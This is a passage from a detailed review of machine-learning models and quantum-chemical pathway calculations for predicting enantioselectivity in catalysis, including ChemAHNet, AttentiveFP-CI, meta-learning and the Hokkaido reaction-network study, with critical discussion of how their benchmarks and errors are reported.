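A graph network starts with a few numbers for each atom, describing properties such as its element and number of bonds. In each round, it mixes every atom's numbers with those of its neighbours, using weights learned in training. After three rounds, an atom's numbers depend on everything within three bonds of it. The network then combines the numbers for all the atoms into one summary, which it uses to calculate the e.e. The ligand and the substrates are usually separate graphs, so the network combines information about them only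 in the summary. As with separate descriptors, it has to learn from the reaction results how the ligand and substrates fit together.

Some networks use three-dimensional coordinates. In *Learning Molecular Chirality via Chiral Determinant Kernels*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a network that takes only distances and angles from these coordinates cannot distinguish mirror images. Reflection changes neither distances nor angles, so such a network would have to predict the same product for a ligand and its mirror image.

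Shi and colleagues add a quantity that does change. Put the four neighbours of a carbon atom in a fixed order. Let **a** and **b** be the vectors from the carbon to neighbours 1 and 2, and **c** the vector from neighbour 3 to neighbour 4. The chirality product is

P = (**a** × **b**) · **c**.

Rotating the molecule leaves P unchanged, but reflecting it reverses the sign of P. With the carbon at the origin and its neighbours at (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), P is −8. Reversing the sign of each neighbour's first coordinate gives the mirror image, for which P is +8. The team tested this on properties of single molecules, such as how they rotate polarised light, not on reactions. But any network needs some input of this kind to predict which enantiomer forms.

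### How ChemAHNet predicts the major enantiomer

ChemAHNet is a neural network that predicts the outcomes of alkene hydrogenation, a reaction that adds two hydrogen atoms to a carbon–carbon double bond. Knowles made L-dopa with a reaction of this type. A team led by Bo Zhang at the Southern University of Science and Technology in China published the network in *Nature Computational Science*. Cheng (2025), one of its developers, describes it in *Chemistry-informed AI predicts outcomes of complex asymmetric hydrogenation* as the first to predict both the selectivity and the major enantiomer when both carbons of the double bond become centres of handedness.

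Predicting R or S directly would make the task harder than necessary, because the labels don't follow the geometry consistently. Chemists assign them by ranking the four groups around the carbon, mainly by atomic number. For example, hydrogen might arrive from the same side in two alkenes that each carry a phenyl group and one other group on the same carbon. If the other group is CH₂CH₃ in the first alkene and CH₂OH in the second, the products have the same arrangement in space but opposite labels, because CH₂CH₃ ranks below phenyl while CH₂OH, with its oxygen, ranks above it. A network trained on labels would have to learn the ranking rules as well as the chemistry.

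A product with two new stereocentres can be labelled (R,R), (S,S), (R,S) or (S,R). Metal catalysts generally add both hydrogens to the same face of the double bond, so a given alkene normally gives only two of these, one from each face. ChemAHNet predicts the interaction mode rather than the label. The interaction mode is how the double bond and its surrounding groups sit on the metal before the hydrogen is added, so the same mode means the same geometry even when the labels differ.

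The network reaches this prediction in three modules:

1. The Moiety Identification Module finds fragments of different sizes in each molecule.
2. The Reaction Components Integration Module combines the fragments from all the components into representations of the molecules.
3. The Molecular Interaction Module learns how the components act together and identifies the interaction mode.

Removing any one of them noticeably lowered the accuracy. The complete network correctly predicted the major product for 88.9% of the test reactions, a much higher share than the models the team compared it with. It therefore gets the handedness wrong in about one in nine reactions, though chemists could often correct this by using the mirror-image ligand. How well this accuracy would hold for an unfamiliar alkene depends on how closely the test reactions resembled the training data, which Cheng does not discuss.

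Cheng calls the learning "descriptor-free", and the network needs no transition-state calculations, but its method of predicting handedness depends on some knowledge of the reaction mechanism. Chemists chose to have it predict the interaction mode because earlier studies of the mechanism had shown how alkenes bind to the metal. For a reaction with an unknown mechanism, they would have to use R and S instead.

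### A complete grid of thiol additions

Zhang's team also tried ChemAHNet on the thiol additions to imines that Zahrt, Denmark and colleagues published in 2019, which Reid and Sigman used in their third test. According to *Recent Developments and Trends in Asymmetric Organocatalysis*, Zahrt, Denmark and colleagues used the data to predict selectivity from average steric occupancy. To calculate it, a program overlays many conformers of a catalyst and finds the fraction that have an atom at each point in the surrounding space.

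The data set has become a standard test for networks. The group combined each of 43 catalysts with each of 25 substrate pairs, giving 1,075 reactions. *Machine learning models for catalytic asymmetric reactions of simple alkenes* (2026) lists the scores of three networks on it, including ChemAHNet and one by Hoque, Jain and colleagues, who wrote the paper. All three have an R² between 0.90 and 0.92 and an RMSE of about 0.2 kcal/mol.

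That looks better than most of the results for nickel, but the test is much easier. The networks trained on a random 80% of the reactions. For a typical test reaction, the training data then include the same catalyst with about 19 other substrate pairs, and the same substrate pair with about 34 other catalysts. A rule with no chemistry in it could do fairly well here:

prediction = average for the catalyst + average for the substrate pair − overall average.

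The rule misses only the interaction between catalyst and substrates. In L-shaped data, most of these averages would come from a single result. Leaving out every result for several catalysts better imitates a search for a new one, because those catalysts then have no averages and the model must predict from their structures alone. Reid and Sigman's test was harder still, because they removed all the thiol additions.

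The grid is also a poor test of whether a model can predict handedness. Only 48 of the 1,075 reactions favour the less common enantiomer, so a model that always predicted the more common one would be right 95.5% of the time.

Cheng takes ChemAHNet's good result on thiol additions as evidence that it can transfer between reactions. The comparison by Hoque and colleagues suggests that the network trained on most of the thiol additions before predicting the rest. If so, the design works for a second kind of reaction, but no one has shown that what the network learned from hydrogenation helps with thiols.

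A network can also learn about catalysts before it is trained on any reaction results. Xu, Cao and Qi (2026), in *Stereoelectronic-aware catalyst embeddings from 2D graphs via 2D-3D multi-view alignment*, describe CatEmb, which turns the drawing of a catalyst into 32 numbers. They collected 12,797 catalysts and ligands and used a program to attach suitable ones to common metals, which brought the total to 66,664 structures. They optimised the structures with xTB.

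CatEmb has two networks. One takes a molecule's flat drawing as input, and the other takes its three-dimensional structure. Training makes their outputs similar for the same molecule and dissimilar for different ones. The second network also learns to reproduce the energy from xTB. After training, the first network can work alone, and the 32 numbers it produces from the drawing reflect the molecule's shape and electronic character. The slow calculations happen once, during training, while the Utah–UCLA pipeline repeats them for each new combination of ligand and substrates. However, CatEmb describes only the catalyst, not the substrates.

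A model using CatEmb, trained on 675 randomly chosen reactions from the thiol grid and tested on 400, had an MAE of 0.147 kcal/mol. Xu and colleagues also used CatEmb to search for a catalyst that works well across many substrates. The search starts with a few random catalysts, then repeatedly tests the ones most similar to the best so far. On a grid of yields for 24 ligands and 64 substrate combinations, it found the best ligand within ten tries in over 60 of 100 simulated searches. Picking ten of the 24 at random would succeed in about 42, so the gain is moderate. Each try also means running one ligand with all 64 combinations, which suits a laboratory with robots better than a chemist with one difficult product.

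### When most published results are good ones

Hoque and colleagues, at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, assembled a collection that looks much more like ordinary published work. It holds 376 reactions of simple alkenes with copper or palladium catalysts: 130 cyclopropanations and 91 aziridinations, which form three-membered rings, and 155 arylations, which attach an aryl group. The ligands are bis(oxazolines) and pyridine-oxazolines, the families that include BOX and PyOx. Combining every catalyst, alkene and partner within each group would give 75,668 reactions, so the collection covers only 0.5% of them, compared with 7% for the L-shaped data.

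The results are also skewed towards successes, because those are mostly what chemists publish, and the average e.e. is 76%. Training a network to reduce its total squared error therefore favours fitting the many good results over the few poor ones, which chemists would most like to recognise in advance. If 90 reactions give 90% e.e., ten give 20%, and a model cannot distinguish them, its best single prediction is the average, 83%, which is close for the 90 but far too high for the ten.

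The team addressed this problem with AttentiveFP-CI, where CI stands for class imbalance. AttentiveFP is a graph network with attention, meaning it learns how much weight to give each atom in the summary. The CI version halves the squared error of every reaction above a chosen e.e., so the rarer poor results count for more. In the example, halving the weight of the 90 good reactions would lower the best single prediction from 83% to 77%.

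The team divided the reactions at random 30 times, using 70% for training, 10% for adjusting the settings and 20% for testing. The average errors, as RMSE in percentage points of e.e., were:

| Input | Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot encoding | Ordinary neural network | 3.7 | 14.4 |
| Fingerprints | Ordinary neural network | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| SMILES | T5Chem | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| SMILES | ULMFiT | 10.9 | 11.3 |
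| SMILES | Transformer | 5.3 | 12.3 |
| Graph | MPNN | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Graph | AttentiveFP | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| Graph | AttentiveFP-CI | 6.2 | 9.8 |

Always predicting the average would give an error of about 22 points, and all the models had lower errors, so they all learned something. A large gap between training and test error is a sign of overfitting. The gap is largest, at nearly 11 points, for the network that uses one-hot encoding, because it can only memorise which ligands and alkenes gave good results.

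Hoque and colleagues prefer AttentiveFP-CI partly because the gap between its training and test errors is only 3.6 points. This is a weak reason, since a model that fits all the data badly can also have a small gap. ULMFiT has the smallest gap in the table but a higher test error, and halving the weights slightly widened AttentiveFP's gap while improving its predictions. The fingerprint network, which the team sets aside as prone to overfitting, has the lowest test error. Its 0.2-point lead means little, because test errors varied by more than a point between random splits, but it gives no reason to choose the more elaborate network. One advantage of AttentiveFP-CI is that chemists can see which atoms it weights heavily. In these reactions, it gave heavy weight to the ligand's chiral carbon, which chemists already knew was important.

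To test how much harm the imbalance does, the team cut a grid of 3,955 palladium couplings with measured yields down to sets of about 500, mostly with high yields. AttentiveFP's error rose from 6.5 to at least 9.1 percentage points of yield. In the set with the smallest rise, the CI weighting reduced the error to 8.7, recovering only about a sixth of the loss. The smaller sets were both more imbalanced and about an eighth the size, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Hoque and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the sparseness of the data, which is consistent with the small benefit from reweighting.

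Random splits also make these models look more accurate than they are on unfamiliar molecules. When the team kept whole molecular frameworks (the rings and the chains that link them) out of the training data, the error of AttentiveFP-CI rose from 9.8 to 13.9 points and varied more between runs. The team takes this as proof that the network can handle unfamiliar frameworks. The network is still more accurate than always predicting the average, but its R² would have dropped from 0.80 to about 0.60 if the test results were as spread out as the whole collection.

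The same error in points of e.e. also represents a larger energy error near the top of the scale, the range that interests drug makers. At 25 °C, going from 76% to 86% takes 0.35 kcal/mol, while going from 89% to 99% takes about 1.5. When the team also trained AttentiveFP on ΔΔG‡, R² fell from 0.77 to 0.58, and they concluded that e.e. is the better target. However, the two R² values are not comparable, because ΔΔG‡ spreads out the high results that e.e. compresses. The model trained on ΔΔG‡ had an RMSE of 0.43 kcal/mol, somewhat above the nickel model's 0.36 in the new experiments on reactions D and G.

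As a demonstration, Hoque and colleagues used AttentiveFP-CI to screen 35 BOX ligands for making a precursor of naproxen. Several had a high predicted e.e., but nobody has yet tested them in the laboratory. The model predicted an e.e. of 92% for a ligand already in use, close to the measured 94%.

### A few examples of a new reaction

At the start of a project, chemists have only a handful of results, too few to train a network. Meta-learning is meant to solve this by training a model on many small prediction tasks, so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. In *A meta-learning approach for selectivity prediction in asymmetric catalysis*, Singh and Hernández-Lobato (2025) applied it to hydrogenation. They started with the database of more than 12,000 published reactions from *Towards Data-driven Design of Asymmetric Hydrogenation of Olefins*, kept those with iridium, rhodium or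 cobalt, and added newer cobalt results. This gave 11,932 reactions, nearly 50 times as many as the 250 published nickel couplings that the Utah–UCLA team used for pre-training.

The model predicts only whether the e.e. will be above 80%, as it was for 65% of the reactions. A network turns each reaction into a point in an abstract space. It takes the average position of the known selective examples as one prototype and that of the unselective examples as another, then assigns a new reaction mainly to whichever prototype is nearer. If the new reaction lies one unit from the selective prototype and two from the other, the probability that it is selective is

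e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 73%.

Training on many tasks adjusts the network so that reactions with similar outcomes tend to lie close together. The examples from a new task are then needed only to set the positions of the two prototypes.

Singh and Hernández-Lobato scored the model by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of reactions predicted to be selective that are selective, and recall is the share of selective reactions that the model finds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.65 because about 65% of the reactions are selective. With 32 examples from the new task, the model did about as well as a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and a graph network, which scored 0.84 and 0.83 after each had trained on all 9,032 training reactions. With all of those reactions as examples, the model scored 0.91.

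These tasks came from dividing the database at random, so a "new" task contained reactions much like the old ones. In a stricter test, Singh and Hernández-Lobato sorted the reactions into ten clusters by similarity and left out one cluster at a time, except for 16 to 64 examples. The model generally scored above 0.80 on eight clusters and lower on the other two, but it beat both conventional methods on every cluster.

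In a follow-up, *Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Reaction Outcome Prediction of Asymmetric Hydrogenation of Olefins*, Singh and Hernández-Lobato (2025) replaced the prototypes with a Gaussian process, which could also guide a search like the one for reaction I. In their best version, the network that feeds the Gaussian process can change slightly for each new task, but a penalty keeps it close to what it learned from other tasks so that it doesn't overfit a handful of examples.

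They trained this model on reactions published from 2000 to 2020 and tested it on 245 from 2023 and 2024. Given eight of the recent reactions as examples, it scored 0.91, against 0.88 for the best conventional model trained on all the older data. The conventional model had none of the recent examples, but in a similar test on unfamiliar alkenes, adding the examples to the conventional models' training data hardly helped. A more serious problem is that the 245 reactions come from only five papers, so the eight examples closely resemble the reactions the model has to predict.

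A chemist choosing ligands can manage eight experiments, but a yes-or-no answer is of limited use. A threshold of 80% would have separated L66, with 85% e.e. for product 23, from L6, with 74%, but it would not help a chemist choose between ligands that give 88% and 95%. The meta-learning models also outperformed conventional ones at a threshold of 90%, which is nearer to what a manufacturer wants.

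### Many results but few alkenes

*Probing machine learning models based on high throughput experimentation data* (Kalikadien, Valsecchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Delft University of Technology and the drug company Janssen to predict the best ligand for a new alkene. The team tested 192 rhodium catalysts on five alkenes under various conditions, which gave 3,552 results. They selected 960 of these results for the models, one for each combination of catalyst and alkene. This complete grid is almost as large as the one for thiols, but it covers only five alkenes, and the models had only limited success predicting results outside the range of their training data.

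The measurements help explain the failure. For three of the alkenes, the catalysts ranked in nearly the same order of selectivity, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.83 (identical orders would give 1). For the other two, the order had no significant correlation with the order for the first three, and the ligands that worked best were much less selective with the first three. A model could not learn this from the 576 results for the first three alkenes, and testing more catalysts on those alkenes would not help.

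Kalikadien and colleagues used computationally demanding DFT calculations to obtain 101 descriptors per catalyst, but these added little to predictions for new alkenes compared with fingerprints or one-hot encoding. The study did not test transition-state descriptors, because the structures contained a placeholder molecule instead of the alkene. The team suggests that including the mechanism could improve such models.

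Descriptors chosen by chemists have compared well with learned ones when both were tested on the same reactions. Kalikadien and colleagues cite an earlier random forest that used quantum-chemical descriptors for 368 hydrogenations of alkenes and imines, with an RMSE of about 8.4 points of e.e. On what appears to be the same set, Hoque and colleagues report errors of 10 to 11 points for AttentiveFP with and without the CI weighting, and 8.6 for ULMFiT. The splits may differ, but the networks show no clear advantage on a dataset of this size.

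Descriptors remain useful even with a thousand reactions. In *Data-Driven Prediction of Enantioselectivity for the Sharpless Asymmetric Dihydroxylation* (2025), Ocampo, Altundas and colleagues from Denmark's group collected 1,007 published results for a reaction that adds two hydroxyl groups to an alkene. Their models use descriptors of the fragments around the double bond and reach an MAE of 0.3 kcal/mol or less. The group then ran the reaction on alkenes outside the data set and found the predictions meaningful. Most of the networks described here have not yet had such a laboratory check.

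Larger collections also bring in more errors from the literature. Kalikadien and colleagues could compare their own measurements with published values for 75 combinations of ligand, alkene and solvent. For 68 of them, at least one published e.e. was within 20 points of the measured one. The other seven differed by more, and all the conflicting values came from a single source. A chemist can check the 52 results behind a small regression one by one, but such errors are much harder to find among 12,000.

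## Computing selectivity from reaction pathways

Chemists can also predict selectivity without measured results. They calculate the energies of the competing pathways with quantum mechanics and derive the ratio of products from those energies. In principle this works even for a reaction that nobody has run, but according to Gallarati and colleagues, screening catalysts this way has succeeded in only a few cases.

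### Why the calculation goes wrong

The energy difference that determines the ratio of enantiomers is often only 1 to 2 kcal/mol, and even a calculation that chemists consider accurate can be off by about 1 kcal/mol. Krieger and Pidko (2021), in *The Impact of Computational Uncertainties on the Enantioselectivity Predictions*, examined how such errors affect predictions for a manganese catalyst that turns a ketone into a chiral alcohol. Their DFT barriers for the two enantiomers differed by 1.4 kcal/mol. Using the calculated energies in a model of the whole catalytic cycle, they predicted 77% e.e., close to the 72% to 75% found in experiments. They call this agreement coincidental. Raising or lowering one of the two barriers by 1.2 kcal/mol moved the prediction as low as 20% or as high as 94%. The same change in a later step, in which the alcohol leaves the metal, moved the e.e. by about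 ten percentage points.

Flexible molecules add another problem, because every transition state has many conformers and chemists have to decide how to combine them. Laplaza, Wodrich and Corminboeuf (2024), in *Overcoming the Pitfalls of Computing Reaction Selectivity from Ensembles of Transition States*, took a simple reaction with two possible products and processed the same kind of data in several ways:

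| Treatment of the conformers | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|
| One conformer for each product | 98:2 |
| Boltzmann average of the 20 lowest for each product | 5:95 |
| Sum of the rates through the 20 lowest for each product | 49:51 |
| Conformers sorted by hand | 4:96 |

The last result agrees with the known behaviour of such molecules. Duplicate conformers can distort both ways of combining the barriers. A Boltzmann average, which is valid only if the conformers interconvert freely, gives too high a barrier when a high-energy conformer is duplicated. Adding the rates, which is valid only if each conformer is a separate route, makes the reaction look too fast when any conformer is duplicated. Counting every route to one enantiomer twice has the same effect as lowering the barrier to that enantiomer by RT ln 2, or 0.41 kcal/mol at 25 °C, so the calculation would predict a 67:33 mixture for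 a reaction that gives a racemate. Laplaza and colleagues wrote a program called marc to sort conformers automatically, and the Utah–UCLA pipeline uses it to choose its conformers.

Chemists may also miss a conformer. *Ensemble Analyzer* describes a reaction between two flexible molecules for which a search through 673 conformers lowered the calculated energy of the transition state by 4.8 kcal/mol.

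The usual calculation also assumes that one known step determines the ratio, that everything before that step has reached equilibrium, and that the step is irreversible. Suppose a substrate settles into a catalyst's pocket in two positions equally often, one leading to S and the other to R, and the barrier to S is 2 kcal/mol lower. If the substrate switches position quickly, nearly all of it reacts over the lower barrier, and the ratio of S to R at 25 °C is 97:3. If it reacts before it can switch, the ratio is 50:50, even though the barriers are the same.

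### Mapping a catalyst with 228 atoms

A team led by Satoshi Maeda at Hokkaido University tried to avoid these assumptions by mapping all the pathways it could find. In *Predicting Enantioselectivity via Kinetic Simulations on Gigantic Reaction Path Networks*, Harabuchi, Staub and colleagues (2026) studied a reaction in which an alcohol group adds to a double bond in the same molecule and closes a ring. The catalyst is an imidodiphosphorimidate (IDPi), a large, flexible, metal-free acid that holds the substrate in a chiral pocket. The catalyst and substrate together contain 228 atoms. Searches of this kind become very demanding above about 50 atoms when they use DFT alone.

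The team therefore replaced most of the DFT calculations with a neural network potential. This is a network that takes the elements and positions of the atoms and returns the energy of the arrangement. The slope of the energy gives the force on each atom, so a program can use the potential to relax structures and follow reactions, much as it would use DFT but far faster. The Hokkaido version learns only a correction to xTB, the fast method in the Utah–UCLA pipeline:

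energy = xTB energy + correction from the network.

The correction is an easier target than the whole energy because xTB already accounts for much of the physics.

Harabuchi and colleagues had no suitable set of structures to train on, so they built one from the search itself. They explored the reaction with an early version of the potential, recalculated a selection of the structures with DFT, retrained the network and searched again. They added 162,128 DFT calculations during the project, and the potential's average error against DFT fell from 9.6 to 0.3 kcal/mol.

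The search uses the artificial force induced reaction (AFIR) method. The program picks two atoms near the reacting site and pushes them and their surroundings together, or pulls them apart, until the molecule crosses a barrier into a new stable structure. It then removes the force and relaxes the path. *Exploration of Reaction Pathways and Chemical Transformation Networks* (2018) explains that the highest point of the forced path is already close to the true transition state. Harabuchi and colleagues used the highest point of each relaxed path as the transition state, whereas the Utah–UCLA pipeline fully optimises each transition state.

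Repeating this from every new structure builds a network in which stable structures are the nodes and reaction paths are the links. The network has 20,920 stable structures and 48,463 paths. A release of the same title by ICReDD (2026), Maeda's institute, gives both 48,463 and "approximately 46,000" as the number of pathways in the kinetic analysis.

### From a network to a ratio

Each path has a barrier in both directions, and each barrier gives a rate constant. If pᵢ is the share of the molecules in structure i, and kᵢⱼ is the rate constant for going from i to j, the share changes as

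dpᵢ/dt = Σⱼ (kⱼᵢ pⱼ − kᵢⱼ pᵢ).

The first term is the flow into the structure and the second is the flow out. If all the molecules start as reactant, solving the equations for every structure simultaneously gives the amounts of R and S after a chosen time. This method doesn't require identifying the selectivity-determining step in advance.

Some structures interconvert in a tiny fraction of a second, while the experiment lasts two days, so simulating every conversion would take far too many time steps. The team instead used rate constant matrix contraction, which removes short-lived structures from the equations and adjusts the rates between their neighbours to account for conversions that pass through them.

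The simulation showed two mechanisms. In one, the substrate picks up a proton and closes the ring in a single step. In the other, it first becomes a carbocation, which has a positively charged carbon, and then closes the ring. The R product forms mainly by the single-step mechanism, but for S the two mechanisms have almost equal energy barriers. If two routes to S are equally fast, calculating only one underestimates the rate by half, equivalent to an error of 0.46 kcal/mol in the barrier at 60 °C.

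The map also shows why a search must include less stable structures. The bound substrate is most stable in a stretched shape, where the two atoms that will join are about 3.9 ångströms apart, but the single-step route starts from a less stable, folded shape.

However, a laboratory observation counts against the carbocation route. Harden, Neese and Bistoni (2022), in *An induced-fit model for asymmetric organocatalytic reactions*, point out that an isomer of the substrate with its double bond in a different place does not react under the same conditions, although it would form the same carbocation. Their own calculations favoured the single-step route.

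### How close the answer came

| | Measured | Calculated by the Hokkaido team |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 84% | 99% |
| Ratio of S to R | 98.5:1.5 | 99.95:0.05 |
| e.e. | 97% | 99.9% |
| Energy difference (kcal/mol) | 2.8 | 4.2 |

The yields are hard to compare because chemists lose some product when they isolate it. The calculation correctly predicted the main enantiomer and that the reaction would be very selective, but its figure for the share of the unwanted enantiomer was thirty times too low. Harabuchi and colleagues describe the error of 1.4 kcal/mol as close to chemical accuracy. The error may be larger, because by the standard formula their calculated ratio of 99.95:0.05 at 60 °C corresponds to 5.0 kcal/mol, not the 4.2 they report.

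A reaction this selective is also an easy test, because errors in the calculated energy hardly change the e.e. near the top of the scale. For product 23 with the ligand L6, which gave 74% e.e., the same error of 1.4 kcal/mol would give a predicted e.e. of either 97% or 22% in favour of the wrong enantiomer. Harabuchi and colleagues acknowledge that less selective reactions would be a stricter test.

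The team knew the experimental result beforehand. Benjamin List's group had published the reaction in 2018, and List is a co-author of the Hokkaido study. The team did not train the potential on the measured ratio, so this is still a calculation from first principles. But the team could compare its choices with the known result, and it replaced the energies of 17 structures in the final simulation to keep them from distorting the analysis. That may have been entirely justified, but a blind prediction would have left less room for doubt about such decisions.

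More accurate energies would not necessarily bring the calculated selectivity closer to the measured one. Harabuchi and colleagues suggest using coupled-cluster theory, which is more accurate than their form of DFT but takes much more computation. Harden and colleagues had already applied it to the same reaction and obtained an energy difference of about 8 kcal/mol, which would mean roughly one molecule of the unwanted form in 180,000. They had sampled thousands of conformers and found more than a hundred transition states lower in energy than those in the original 2018 work. The DFT result may have been closer to experiment because its errors happened to cancel, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

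Both studies also treated the solvent as a uniform medium instead of individual molecules. *London Dispersion in Confined Chiral Ion-Pair Asymmetric Catalysis* (Baldinelli and Bistoni, 2026), a later account of this family of catalysts, reports that weak attractions between the solvent and the catalyst–substrate complex can shift the selectivity. Baldinelli and Bistoni put the search for the right structures first, because applying accurate theory to the wrong structures gives a more precise answer that is still wrong.

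The method currently takes too much computing for everyday use. The team studied only one catalyst and one substrate. For this, one round of the search needed 45 million force calculations with the neural network potential, and the last and largest batch of DFT calculations, about 60,000, used some 30,000 processor cores of the supercomputer Fugaku.

Smaller systems are much easier. Li, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Chemical Mechanistic Discovery through Agentic Reasoning and Validation*, gave an AI agent called ARCHE the reactants, product, catalyst, solvent and temperature of a published aldol reaction, but not the measured selectivity. The agent proposed mechanisms, ran the DFT calculations and found 12 transition states, including all nine from an earlier study by chemists. Within 24 hours it calculated an energy difference of 1.9 kcal/mol, against 1.6 from experiment, or about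 92% e.e. against 88%. This is impressively close, though it is one reaction with a small catalyst. The agent could also look up literature on similar reactions, so it did not have to discover the type of mechanism from scratch.

### An error of 0.25 against what?

The Hokkaido potential's energies differ from DFT by 0.3 kcal/mol on average, but the prediction from the whole calculation differed from experiment by at least 1.4 kcal/mol. Readers can easily confuse the two errors, especially when an abstract gives only the smaller one.

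Simone Gallarati, who later built the Utah–UCLA models, worked on an earlier example at the Swiss university EPFL. *Reaction-based machine learning representations for predicting the enantioselectivity of organocatalysts* (Gallarati, Fabregat and Laplaza, 2021) describes a model for metal-free catalysts that add a propargyl group, a short chain with a triple bond, to an aldehyde. The model takes as input the structures of the intermediates just before and just after the selectivity-determining transition state, so it doesn't require computing the transition state for a new catalyst. According to *Benchmarking machine-readable vectors of chemical reactions on computed activation barriers*, the data set contains 754 such structures with barriers from DFT.

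The model predicted these barriers with an average error as low as 0.25 kcal/mol. *Theoretical Perspectives in Organocatalysis* reports an R² of 0.97 for the e.e. of catalysts outside the training data, far higher than any in the nickel study. But those e.e. values also came from DFT, so the test shows that the model is a good substitute for DFT without showing how well either agrees with experiment. If DFT overestimates an energy difference by 1.4 kcal/mol, a model that matches DFT to within 0.25 kcal/mol will be off by 1.15 to 1.65 kcal/mol.

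The Utah–UCLA errors of 0.16 to 0.29 kcal/mol on new experiments are similar in size but measure something different, because they include errors from xTB, the templates and the regression, as well as the scatter of the measurements. A model trained on calculated values also has an easier task in one respect, because its targets contain no experimental noise and all come from the same method.

The e.e. depends on the difference between two barriers, so the average error per barrier can understate the error in that difference. If the errors of the two barriers are independent and follow a bell curve, an average error of 0.25 for each becomes about 0.35 for the difference. Errors that the two barriers share would cancel, making the error in the difference smaller.

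### Generating transition states

Every method in this section needs transition states, and finding them still takes a lot of trial and error. *A unified framework for automated transition state generation to accelerate mechanistic exploration* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to propose them from a drawing. The preprint has two parts, a library called UniTS-Lib and a generator called UniTS-Gen.

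For the library, a program extracted atomic coordinates from the supplements of 346 publications and prepared more than 10,000 calculations. The team optimised each structure again with the same form of DFT, then checked its vibrational frequencies and whether it matched the expected molecule. Although the calculations started from published coordinates, only 4,391 of them, fewer than 44%, produced a usable transition state.

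UniTS-Gen is a diffusion model trained to remove random noise added to atoms' positions. To make a new structure, it starts from random positions and removes noise step by step, guided by the drawing of the reactants and a list of the atoms that react. Different random starts can give different conformers, or transition states that lead to different stereoisomers.

In the most relevant test, the team held back 403 transition states whose chemical formulas did not occur in the training data, then generated one structure for each and optimised it with DFT. In 68.7% of cases the optimisation reached a saddle point, the mountain-pass shape that defines a transition state. After checking by hand, the team accepted the structure as the right transition state in 41.9% of all cases. About four in ten of the saddle points were therefore wrong, and some described only the rotation of a side group.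 Rasmussen and Jensen found this weakness in counting imaginary frequencies.

A success rate of 42% from a single attempt is useful because researchers can run the generator again. It is less useful for predicting e.e., which requires the lowest transition state for both enantiomers. If the generator finds the lowest one for R but only the second lowest for S, the prediction will be wrong even though both structures are genuine. A missed conformer can matter a lot: for one ring-forming reaction in the preprint, UniTS-Gen led to a barrier of 32.1 kcal/mol, 3.1 below the value in an existing data set whose makers had searched extensively.

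For nickel chemists, the main uncertainty is how well the generator handles metals. The library covers 42 elements, including many transition metals, and the generator produced correct transition states containing iron and ruthenium. It did worse on elements missing from its training data and on structures larger than any in that data. It is hard to judge its performance on metals from the overall success rate. Both of the team's demonstrations of selectivity are metal-free, and neither concerns enantiomers. In one, a radical attacks either a C–H or a C–F bond, and the barriers differ by 4.5 kcal/mol, a gap so wide that errors large enough to ruin a prediction of e.e. would not change which bond is favored.

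### Replacement or raw material

Faster and more accurate pathway calculations could eventually make models like the Utah–UCLA one unnecessary. The calculations need no earlier experiments, so an unfamiliar substrate, such as the acetal in reaction I, would be no harder to handle than any other. A full network also gives rates, so the chemists might have known in advance about the BOX ligands that made almost no product in reaction D. It would also establish which step determines the selectivity, which the regressions on nickel could only suggest.

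The amount of computing these calculations require is falling quickly. The Hokkaido team had to train a potential for a single reaction, but others are developing general potentials that need no retraining. *Quantum-accurate atomistic modeling of enzyme catalysis using a machine learned potential* (Gao, Shayesteh Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses one to simulate complete enzymes in water, with up to 54,000 atoms, so size alone is no longer the obstacle.

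Nickel remains difficult for general potentials to model. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025) describes a large collection of DFT calculations for training them. Its developers computed their new reaction paths for metal complexes only in the state with the most unpaired electrons. Nickel complexes can often react in states with fewer unpaired electrons, and a potential trained on these paths would have to extrapolate to those states. *Challenges for Kinetics Predictions via Neural Network Potentials*, an earlier study with the same AFIR method, found that general-purpose potentials also become unreliable in path searches when the artificial forces are strong.

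Accuracy is the stronger reason to expect that chemists will keep using regressions. L66 and L65 differed by 0.41 kcal/mol for product 23, and the Hokkaido calculation's error was more than three times as large. A regression can correct errors that follow a pattern, much as a few nickel results can correct the scale of predictions made from palladium data. If DFT exaggerates the energy differences in a regular way, its values still make a very good descriptor, and the chemist needs a few experiments instead of dozens.

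*Rapid Generation of Transition-State Conformer Ensembles via Constrained Distance Geometry* cites work on ruthenium-catalysed hydrogenations in which using descriptors from many conformers of the transition state, rather than only the lowest-energy one, cut the error in predicted e.e. by 20%. Xu and colleagues suggest that structures from their generator could be used in selectivity models even before DFT has refined them. Such a generator could remove the Utah–UCLA pipeline's need for templates, which currently limit it to mechanisms that chemists have already worked out.

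In the near future, these calculations are more likely to supply descriptors than to predict selectivity directly, because descriptors can be useful despite errors that would spoil a direct prediction. New evidence could quickly change that, though. The Hokkaido study covers one catalyst, so it cannot show whether the errors are the same across catalysts. If they are, the calculated differences would rank ligands correctly, and a chemist could choose one without regression. Researchers could test this by repeating the calculation for five or six catalysts with a wide range of measured e.e. values, keeping those values hidden until the end.
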